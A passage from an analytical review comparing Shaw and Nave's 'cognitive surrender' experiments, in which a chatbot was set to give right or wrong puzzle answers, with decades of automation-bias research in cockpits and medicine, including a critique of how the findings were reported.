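Shaw and Nave treat surrender as a separate kind of behaviour. In their view, a person doing ordinary offloading uses information from the aid to reach a conclusion, whereas a person who surrenders takes the conclusion itself from the aid. Their definition also includes handing over responsibility, which isn't mental work and isn't part of Risko and Gilbert's account of offloading. For example, a manager who studies two job candidates carefully and then follows a chatbot's choice, to have something to blame, has given up responsibility without saving any effort.

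The alternative is to treat surrender as offloading in which the person hands over the judgment itself and checks nothing. Pasting a question into a chatbot is a physical action that reduces mental work, so it meets the 2016 definition. Maier and colleagues take this view when they call adopting AI output without engaging with the task an extreme case of offloading. *PAUSE* places offloading and surrender on a spectrum. Its term "AI-associated cognitive offloading" means routinely substituting a chatbot's output for one's own reasoning, which is close to what Shaw and Nave mean by surrender.

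People also trusted memory aids without checking them before chatbots existed. Someone who reads from a stored list tends to believe it, even if another person has altered it. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) is about this danger in ordinary memory aids.

The evidence fits the second view better. Low confidence is associated with heavier use of reminders and more requests for full answers, and a wish to avoid effort seems to contribute to both. People can also move from one end to the other gradually, asking a chatbot for a hint on one sum, an intermediate result on the next and the whole answer after that. These experiments don't identify a point at which a different psychological process takes over. Responsibility is still a difference in theory, but none of the experiments measured it.

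"Surrender" is still a useful term, because a person who has handed over the whole question is less able to catch a mistake. Showing that it differs in kind from offloading would take stronger evidence. For example, an experiment could have the same people set reminders and consult a chatbot, and advise them on when to rely on each. If the advice stopped them from overusing reminders but they still accepted the chatbot's wrong answers, that would suggest two different processes.

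## Automation bias: how it works and whether surrender is different

Shaw and Nave set automation bias aside as too narrow because they take it to mean particular mistakes with automated tools. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term, were just as interested in what people stop doing before they make those mistakes. They brought it into use in 1996, while studying computerized flight aids with NASA's Ames Research Center. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) explains that cockpit computers now not only flew the plane but also worked out fuel-efficient routes, diagnosed faults, and recommended decisions or carried them out. A pilot who used to piece together a problem from a row of dials could read the computer's conclusion instead.

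### The definition and its two errors

In a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that result from using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." The definition covers both the errors and their cause, which is that the person uses the aid's signal as a mental shortcut instead of checking the evidence.

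A pilot risks an omission error when a plane climbs past the altitude where it should have levelled off and no alert sounds. The altimeter shows the mistake, but a pilot who counts on the alert may not look. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives an example of a commission error based on an earlier simulator exercise. After a loud bang, the computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. A pilot who follows this advice shuts down the only good engine.

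Some later definitions are narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information." Read strictly, this applies only to people who have that information. The 1998 definition also covers the pilot who never looked at the altimeter, which brings it closer to cognitive surrender.

### The 1999 experiment

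Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment in 1999, and Skitka's NASA report describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or get them wrong, but the gauges and map were always right.

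Each student faced 100 events, and half the students had the aid. The table shows how many events students got right on average, grouped by what the aid did.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 71.9 (82%) | 83.0 (94%) |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 5.8 (97%) | 3.6 (59%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 (100%) | 2.1 (35%) |
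| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The unaided students got practically all six of the events with wrong instructions right. Their score of about 6 is calculated from their other scores (83.68 − 71.85 − 5.82). Students with the aid followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions on average, and only one student followed none.

These students thought the aid was fallible. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also did better overall than the students without it. But even with perfect instruments to check, they scored 88.7, hardly better than the aid, which was right on 88 of the 100 events.

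Shaw and Nave predict this pattern for surrender, including the fall in performance that Nave considers most informative. Skitka's students who had the aid did worse than those without it, both when the aid missed an event and when it gave a wrong instruction.

Shaw and Nave's definition of surrender includes handing over responsibility, which automation researchers were measuring long before chatbots were common. After the experiment, Skitka asked the aided students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to have made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. These figures come from only 39 students, some of whom may have been explaining away their mistakes.

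### Does accountability help?

People may relax because the aid seems to be in charge, so Mosier and colleagues tested in 1998 whether making pilots answer for the results would keep them alert. The pilots flew "glass cockpit" planes, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Telling them that they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they performed and how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and they made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember seeing supporting cues that had not been there, which resembles Shaw and Nave's suggestion that people may come to mistake the AI's reasoning for their own.

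In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students, who made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The two results are compatible if professional pilots already expect to answer for what they do, because an experimenter's reminder would then add little. But the link between pilots' sense of accountability and their errors came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

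Other remedies worked less well. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. Telling students only that they must verify did not clearly help, and none of these measures reduced omissions.

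### Failing to look, and looking without seeing

A person who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving students written scenarios. In the one about the burning engine, 70 students read what the computer and the gauges indicated and how reliable each was. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight experiments had mostly failed to check.

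Some commission errors may come from a preference for acting. In scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant, students tended to side with whichever source recommended action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. The wrong instructions in the flight experiments also told people to do something, usually when the gauges called for no action. A preference for acting can't explain why someone accepts a chatbot's price for the ball, because writing down 5 cents is as much an action as writing down 10.

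By 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had concluded that people made commission errors partly because they failed to check and partly because they believed the aid's judgment was better than their own.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave a fuller account in a 2010 review. They argued that automation bias has much in common with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and that both depend on attention. In their model, an operator with several tasks and a reliable aid shifts attention from the raw information to other tasks. Usually the aid is right and nothing bad happens, which encourages the operator to do the same next time. Noticing a failure can bring their attention back, but if the aid fails while their attention is elsewhere, they may miss the problem or follow bad advice.

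Looking at the instruments doesn't always prevent automation bias, either. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, some people accepted a wrong diagnosis even after calling up the readings that contradicted it, because they hadn't taken in what they saw. Someone could read every line of a chatbot's explanation in the same way, so time spent reading is weak evidence that a person hasn't surrendered.

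### Experts are affected too

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Skitka's result with training suggests that the second claim is slightly too strong, at least for commission errors. But their main point about experts has held up well in medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experimenters had set an unusually high error rate, so the figures don't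 estimate how often this happens in hospitals.

Automation bias also occurs in everyday practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

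Recent studies suggest that people's background affects how prone they are to automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. The paper attributes this to training, although people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on invented breast-imaging cases. Those with more training had much lower odds of showing the bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain.

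### How hard the advice is to check

Most early experiments had people do several things at once, and researchers came to think that automation bias occurred only under those conditions. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found that it also occurred when people had a single task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automated advice was hard to verify.

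"Verification complexity" is how much a person has to work through and keep in mind to tell whether the aid is right. Checking a warning about one gauge takes a glance, but checking a suggested diagnosis may mean combining symptoms, test results and the patient's history, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis. Lyell and Coiera suggest that multitasking and difficult checks have the same effect because both use up mental capacity.

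The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a group that had no aid. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that people prescribing drugs with computer alerts made both kinds of error, but neither interruptions nor a more complex task made a difference. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the aid would also have done harm.

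The idea is still relevant to chatbots, because people often ask them about things they would struggle to check. Verifying a summary of a long report, for instance, requires reading at least part of the report. But the bat-and-ball problem is a single task with an answer that is easy to check. On Lyell and Coiera's account, automation bias should be weak there, yet people in the first Wharton experiment followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

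### Physicians with faulty chatbot advice

Between June and August 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a more direct test of language models with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

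Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with sound advice also ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed advice. Both groups had sound advice on three cases, so the harm on the other three was probably greater than these averages. Participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

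The trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice but had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the bad advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. Skitka's experiment included an unaided group, so the older evidence is stronger in this respect.

The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

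Marking which answers need checking seems more useful than a general instruction to verify, which had barely helped Skitka's students. But the ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians were using one automated aid to decide how far to trust another. The scores also don't show whether a given physician thought harder about the badly rated cases or just dropped the advice.

### Is surrender something else?

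Shaw and Nave write that a person who surrenders "no longer constructs an answer, but adopts one" from an external system. This seems to be the same process as in the 1998 definition, in which automated cues replace a person's own search for information. *Black Box Warning* quotes a plainer statement by Skitka and colleagues, who thought automated cues made people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information." Someone who asks a chatbot the bat-and-ball question and writes down its wrong answer of 10 cents has made what they call a commission error.

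The clearest difference in definition is that surrender includes accepting correct answers, whereas automation bias, as Mosier and colleagues defined it, consists of errors. But the students in the 1999 experiment didn't know in advance when the aid would be right, so they had no reason to treat the 88 correct prompts differently from the rest. The habit behind their errors was probably present when the aid was right, too. Complacency, the older term for too little monitoring, can also describe an operator whose system never fails. "Surrender" does have the advantage of covering both correct and incorrect answers, since people who rely on a chatbot that is nearly always right will make few errors even if they think very little.

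People also ask a chatbot for an answer, whereas a warning light comes on by itself. Choosing to ask could be a first step in handing over the problem. But the physicians in Pakistan chose whether to consult ChatGPT, and the researchers still called the result automation bias. People who ask can also make omission errors. If a chatbot's summary of a contract leaves out a risk, the person who asked for it may miss the risk for much the same reason that a pilot misses a failure that triggers no alert.

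Asking the AI first does expose a gap in how some researchers measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, counts cases in which a person makes a correct judgment and then abandons it for the AI's wrong one. This excludes mistakes the person would have made without the AI. But someone who consults a chatbot before forming a view has no first judgment to abandon, so this method would miss many cases of surrender that the 1998 definition would include.

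Chatbots also differ from alarms in that they give reasons. A fire warning shows the pilot which engine to shut down, while a chatbot can give the user a whole argument to adopt. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The effect can be large without reasons, since Dratsch's radiologists were responding to suggested ratings. Reasons may even improve accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possibilities, or step-by-step reasoning. The advice included the model's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, perhaps because they could check it.

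The bat-and-ball problem is better evidence that surrender differs from automation bias. People accepted wrong answers to it without the heavy workload or difficult checks we would expect from Lyell and Coiera's account. Chatbots may weaken the impulse to check in a way that older aids did not. Or people solving puzzles for an experimenter may not have cared enough to do the addition, in which case no new concept is needed.

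When a person accepts a wrong answer from an AI, surrender looks like the same process as automation bias, although the term covers more cases, including accepting correct answers. Shaw and Nave could distinguish the two more firmly if surrender were a lasting disposition to depend on AI across subjects. The cockpit and hospital experiments can't show whether it is, because each tested people on one kind of task with one kind of aid.

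## The three Wharton experiments: design and results

The Wharton experiments also used one kind of task and one kind of aid, but participants could ignore the aid. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

### How the experiments worked

Each participant answered seven CRT problems, in which the tempting first answer is wrong. Shaw and Nave used reworded versions because many people know the originals. *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that 44% of 2,272 people in a community sample had already seen the test or something like it, and that they scored higher than the rest. Rewording makes a problem harder to recognize, but someone who remembers the method can still apply it.

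Where a chatbot was available, it was ChatGPT, running GPT-4o in a window within the survey, and people could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions fixed its answer to each problem, so GPT-4o's own skill at puzzles hardly mattered. The answer was randomly set to be either the right one or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. For the bat-and-ball question, for example, it would have given either 5 cents, which is correct, or 10 cents. On other subjects the chatbot behaved normally, and Shaw told The Capitol Forum that people could have chatted with it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards.

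A "trial" is one person answering one problem. Brain-Only trials had no chatbot. AI-Accurate trials had a chatbot that would give the right answer if asked, and AI-Faulty trials had one that would give the wrong answer. A trial counts as AI-Faulty even if the person never opened the chat, which affects how to interpret nearly every result below.

Shaw and Nave recorded whether participants consulted the chatbot and whether their final answers were right. They also calculated how often participants who consulted it on a trial then adopted its answer (the follow rate) or rejected it (the override rate). Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the problems, they filled in short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

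Shaw told Dolan that showing people a made-up "AI-generated answer" is not the same as letting them decide whether, when and how to ask. The Wharton experiments let people choose whether to open the chatbot, which is closer to how people use chatbots, but those who opened it may have differed from those who didn't in other ways too. The experiments randomized whether the chatbot was right, so any difference between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials must come from its answers.

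### Study 1: working with and without a chatbot

For Study 1, Shaw and Nave brought 359 people into a university laboratory. They assigned 121 at random to work alone and gave the other 238 the chatbot.

| Type of trial | Chatbot consulted | Advice followed, if consulted | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Only | – | – | 45.8% |
| AI-Accurate | 54.4% | 92.7% | 71.0% |
| AI-Faulty | 52.8% | 79.8% | 31.5% |

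The people working alone did about as well as participants in earlier studies, who Shaw says typically got half of such problems right. Those with the chatbot opened it about equally often on both types of trial, as one would expect, since they couldn't know in advance which answer it would give.

Participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they received but only 7.3% of the right ones, a statistically significant difference. Some were evidently checking the answers, or at least sensed that something was off. But they still adopted about four in five of the wrong answers, on problems where a little arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

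Compared with working alone, having access to a chatbot that was right raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and having access to one that was wrong lowered it by 14 points (15 in Shaw and Nave's abstract). These figures are averages over all the trials on which the chatbot was available, including the nearly half on which participants didn't open it, so they probably understate how much its answers affected the people who did consult it. Wharton Executive Education incorrectly describes them as the changes that occurred when participants consulted the AI.

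People with the chatbot were also more confident, with an average rating of 77.0 compared with 65.3 for those working alone. The best estimate was that their confidence fell by about one point for each additional AI-Faulty trial they faced, but the data were also compatible with no drop. Because each person gave a single rating for the whole test, Study 1 can't show whether people felt sure of the particular answers they got wrong.

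### Study 2: a 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave expected people in a hurry to rely on the chatbot more. In Study 2 they recruited 485 people, 138 through the laboratory and 347 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They randomly assigned 228 of them to a 30-second countdown on every problem, and the other 257 had no time limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on six of the seven problems and worked without it on one, placed at random, as a baseline. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

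The time limit did not raise chatbot use. Participants consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of trials with the limit and 53.9% without it. One likely reason is that they had only 30 seconds to read the problem, type a question, read the reply and enter an answer, so asking the chatbot may not have been the quickest option. A student with an essay due in an hour is under a different kind of time pressure, because a chatbot does save time on an essay.

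The time limit also did not clearly change how people treated the advice. Without it, they followed 80.3% of the right answers and 74.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 67.4% and 72.3% under the limit. The statistical model showed no reliable change in how well people told good advice from bad, even though those under the limit followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Some of them may have opened the chat but run out of time before they could enter its answer.

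For the main comparison, Shaw and Nave divided people by how often they used the chatbot. They called the 315 people who used it at least twice "AI-Users" and the 170 who used it once or never "Independents". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Group and type of trial | No time limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Brain-Only | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Independents, chatbot available | 51.5% | 34.0% |
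| AI-Users, AI-Accurate | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| AI-Users, AI-Faulty | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The Independents did about as well as people with no chatbot, and the time limit lowered their accuracy by about as much. The AI-Users' accuracy depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. They scored about 60 percentage points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, with or without the time limit. When it was right, AI-Users under the time limit solved 71.3% of the problems, far more than people with no chatbot and no time limit. This is what Shaw and Nave mean when they write that AI can "buffer" the effects of time pressure. When the chatbot was wrong, AI-Users under the time limit solved only about one problem in eight.

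The buffering was only partial, since the time limit still lowered AI-Users' scores by eight or nine points on both types of trial, compared with more than 17 for the Independents. People sorted themselves into the two groups, so the comparison doesn't prove that an Independent would have coped better by opening the chat. The gap between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials among the AI-Users is firmer evidence, because wrong AI answers were randomly assigned to their problems.

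### Study 3: payment and feedback

Study 3 was designed to find a way to reduce surrender. If people follow a chatbot because checking its answers isn't worth the trouble, giving them a reason to check should help. As an example, Nave told The Capitol Forum that most people could multiply 1,347 by 12 but wouldn't bother without a reason, such as an offer of $100.

Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people through Prolific and randomly divided them into two groups. In one group, each correct answer earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery, and participants learned immediately after each answer whether it was correct. The control group received neither bonuses nor feedback. As in Study 2, everyone did one problem without the chatbot. The table gives the share of correct answers.

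| Group and type of trial | Control | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Brain-Only | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Everyone, AI-Accurate | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Everyone, AI-Faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| AI-Users, AI-Accurate | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| AI-Users, AI-Faulty | 26.8% | 40.6% |

The clearest improvement was in how people handled the advice they asked for. With payment and feedback, they rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, up from 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so general distrust of the chatbot doesn't explain the improvement. In the control group, people rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

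People who received payment and feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them. They scored 45.5% on AI-Faulty trials, compared with 64.2% without a chatbot. Among AI-Users, the gap in accuracy between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials shrank only from about 50 percentage points to about 44.

Accuracy also improved where the chatbot played no part. Scores on the Brain-Only problem rose by 22 points, and the Independents improved by about 20. Shaw and Nave found no sign that payment and feedback helped more on AI-Faulty trials than on AI-Accurate ones. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people working harder at the puzzles in general rather than from greater wariness of the chatbot. Working harder can also help people reject the chatbot's wrong answers, since someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can tell that 10 is wrong.

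Shaw and Nave did not test payment and feedback separately, so Study 3 cannot show which made the difference. Feedback can make people more careful even without payment, because someone who copies the chatbot's answer and immediately sees that it was wrong learns not to trust the next one. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to apply the result at work, because an employer can reward accuracy, but few of the questions people ask a chatbot there get immediate feedback.

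Shaw and Nave also used feedback to test why people defer to the chatbot. They reasoned that if people deferred only because they believed it was accurate, seeing it make mistakes should weaken their deference. Deference did weaken but didn't disappear, and Shaw and Nave take this as a sign that surrender is more than a rule of thumb about AI's accuracy. The evidence for that is thin, because the chatbot was available on only six problems and gave faulty answers on about half of them. A participant had perhaps three chances to see it make a mistake, and only if they consulted it each time. People who already had months of good experience with ChatGPT might reasonably need more than that to change their minds.

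This time people rated their confidence after every answer, before any feedback. Their confidence averaged 82.2 on problems with the chatbot available and 77.5 on the one without it. They were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to answer correctly or incorrectly. But an answer that someone rated 10 points higher had 22% greater odds of being correct, so people still had some sense of which answers were less likely to be right.

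### The pooled result

Shaw and Nave also pooled the three studies with a small online sample of 81 people, collected to check Study 1, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The main result is that the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times as high on AI-Accurate trials as on AI-Faulty ones (odds ratio 16.07, 95% confidence interval 11.50 to 22.46).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so a value of 1 means no difference. Using the percentages from Study 1:

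odds on AI-Accurate trials = 0.710 ÷ 0.290 = 2.45

odds on AI-Faulty trials = 0.315 ÷ 0.685 = 0.46

odds ratio = 2.45 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 5.3

Shaw and Nave report a ratio of about 14 for the same comparison. Theirs is larger because their statistical model accounts for differences in people's ability and in the puzzles' difficulty. It estimates how the odds change for a given person on a given puzzle. Simple percentages mix strong and weak reasoners, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The pooled figure of 16.07 comes from the same kind of model.

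Shaw and Nave write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the AI was right. This figure is a ratio of odds, not of the number of problems people got right. In Study 1, people got a little more than twice as many problems right when the AI was right as when it was wrong (71.0% compared with 31.5%).

They also report Cohen's *h*, a measure of the distance between two percentages:

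*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two percentages written as proportions. The formula gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 5% to 10%, which doubles how often something happens, counts for about twice as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. By convention, an *h* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For Study 1, *h* was 0.81, and for the pooled data it was 0.82, so the difference is large by this standard too.

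In the pooled data, the odds ratio was 15.50 under ordinary conditions, 14.28 with the time limit, and 11.05 with payment and feedback. The confidence interval for the last figure, 6.48 to 18.83, includes 15.50, so it is unclear whether payment and feedback narrowed the gap on this measure. They did raise accuracy on both types of trial.

Shaw and Nave also found what they call a "dose–response relationship": people who consulted the chatbot more often did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. But participants chose how often to consult it, so heavy users may have been people who were inclined to accept its answers anyway.

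### Who followed the chatbot?

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. In Study 2, trust again predicted both using the chatbot and adopting its answers.

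In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice (odds ratio 0.23). In Study 2, there was no clear link between fluid intelligence and following the chatbot. This may be because the Study 2 analysis seems to have combined right and wrong advice, and a good reasoner should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The people in Study 2 who relied on the chatbot (AI-Users) and those who left it closed (Independents) also had almost identical fluid intelligence scores, 6.12 and 6.16 out of 13.

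Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, may protect people partly by making them less likely to consult the chatbot. In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition used the chatbot less and did better on AI-Faulty trials, but once they had opened the chat, they were not reliably less likely to adopt its answers. In Study 2, AI-Users scored slightly lower on need for cognition than Independents. Shaw and Nave report this difference as highly significant, but they seem to have treated each person's trials as if they came from different people, which exaggerates the certainty. When they modelled chatbot use directly, its link to need for cognition was too weak to rule out chance.

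Study 1 also measured the need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People who scored higher asked the chatbot no more often than others, but when they did ask, they had about twice the odds of adopting its answer.

The pooled analysis measured how each trait changed the gap between AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty trials. The odds ratio between them was 2.81 times as large for each additional standard deviation of trust. It was 0.83 times as large for need for cognition and 0.69 times as large for fluid intelligence, so the gap was smaller for people who scored higher on either trait. The result for need for cognition is borderline (confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Wharton Executive Education calls the patterns across the studies "consistent," which describes the results for trust better than those for the other two traits.

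People filled in the trust questionnaire after using the chatbot, so someone who had just caught it making a mistake might have reported trusting AI less. Part of the link between trust and following could therefore exist because people's experience in the experiment affected their trust, rather than because their trust affected whether they followed the chatbot. This is especially likely in Study 3, where half of the participants had received feedback on every answer.

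### What the 80% figure means

The best-known figure from the experiments is that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time, as The Next Web put it. It comes from Study 1 and covers only the AI-Faulty trials, in which the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, where people chose to consult it. They consulted it on 52.8% of AI-Faulty trials and followed its advice on 79.8% of those, or about 42% of all AI-Faulty trials.

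Shaw told Dolan that the follow rates came from Study 1 and were "conditional on chat use." In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw rounded up slightly and said that people adopted wrong answers "over 80% of the time." Shaw had just said that this applied once they had consulted ChatGPT, but the condition is easy to miss when someone quotes the number without the sentence before it.

The 80% is a share of trials, not of people, since the same person could follow the chatbot's wrong answer on one problem and reject it on the next. Similarly, the experiments found that participants used the chatbot on over half of the trials, but Tangermann, in *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, an article for the technology site Futurism, writes that over half of the participants chose to use it. In Study 2, for instance, 315 of the 485 participants used it at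 least twice, while the overall rate of use was 52% of trials.

Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* contains a similar mistake. It reports that across 1,372 participants and more than 9,500 trials, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time. That percentage comes from the pooled data, but it also covers only the trials on which people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer.

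When people asked the chatbot about a puzzle and it gave them the tempting wrong answer, they usually adopted it. The rate was 72.3% with the time limit in Study 2. It was lower, at 57.7%, in Study 3 when people had money at stake and learned their results straight away.

### Limits that Shaw and Nave acknowledge

Shaw described the experiments to Dolan as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" but said they don't cover all the ways people use AI in everyday life. The controlled setting let Shaw and Nave isolate the effect of the chatbot's answers, but they point out that people outside the laboratory use AI among other people and with their own motives. They suggest studying financial apps, online health platforms and shopping recommendations. They also accept that the CRT captures only one form of reasoning.

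Each person took part once and worked on seven problems. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months might learn where it fails, or might trust it more because it seldom does, and Shaw and Nave don't know which effect would be stronger. They add that a chatbot that remembers its user might change how much that person trusts it.

They also list influences they did not test. Having to answer to someone else or seeing the task framed differently might make people more careful. Age, gender, personality, neurotypicality and skill with technology could affect how readily a person surrenders. Shaw told Dolan that the next steps would be field studies in medicine, law and education, and a search for changes to chatbots and people's habits that reduce uncritical reliance without losing the benefits of AI.

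## What the experiments can and cannot show about how people were thinking

In Study 1, Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people opened the chat, what they answered and how confident they felt. They concluded from these measures that the chatbot's presence "displaced internal reasoning." To draw that conclusion, they needed a rule for deciding which answers count as surrender.

### The scoring rule

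Shaw and Nave classified the trials in which a person consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They scored a trial as cognitive surrender if the person adopted that answer, and as cognitive offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly. If the person rejected it but still answered incorrectly, they scored the trial as a failed override. Across the studies, 73.2% of these trials counted as surrender, 19.7% as offloading and 7.1% as failed overrides.

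With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%. Under the time limit, offloading fell to 6.2% and failed overrides rose to 13.8%, so surrender made up the remaining 80.0%. That is higher than the 72.3% follow rate for the same condition in Study 2. The preprint's main text doesn't explain the gap, but excluding trials that timed out would produce a similar one.

"Offloading" is an odd name for rejecting the chatbot's answer, because someone who rejects it and solves the puzzle has done the work alone. The rule also leaves out every trial on which the chatbot was right, so it can't count as offloading a case where someone has the chatbot do the algebra, tests the result and accepts it.

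In Study 1, people who received a right answer from the chatbot nearly always adopted it. Some presumably copied it, some checked it, and some had already solved the problem, but their answers were the same, so the rule can't distinguish them. People opened the chat on about half the trials where it was available, and the advice was wrong on about half of those, so the rule can sort only about a quarter of the trials with a chatbot.

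Even there, people who think in very different ways can get the same score. Suppose the chatbot says that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents:

| What the person does | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reply without thinking about the problem | 10 cents | Surrender |
| Thinks of 10 cents alone, then asks the chatbot to confirm it | 10 cents | Surrender |
| Studies the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing | 10 cents | Surrender |
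| Remembers the puzzle from school and ignores the reply | 5 cents | Offloading |
| Adds up the prices, sees the mistake and works out the answer | 5 cents | Offloading |
| Suspects a trick but gets the algebra wrong | 15 cents | Failed override |

Only the first person clearly fits the definition of surrender. The fourth hasn't offloaded anything or done much thinking.

The rule also makes it harder to interpret the findings about who surrenders. Shaw and Nave report that people with higher fluid intelligence had much lower odds of surrendering rather than offloading (odds ratio 0.37). But a trial counts as offloading only if the person solved the puzzle, so people who are good at puzzles would score as offloaders more often even if they were no more suspicious of the chatbot than anyone else.

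### What an answer reveals about thinking

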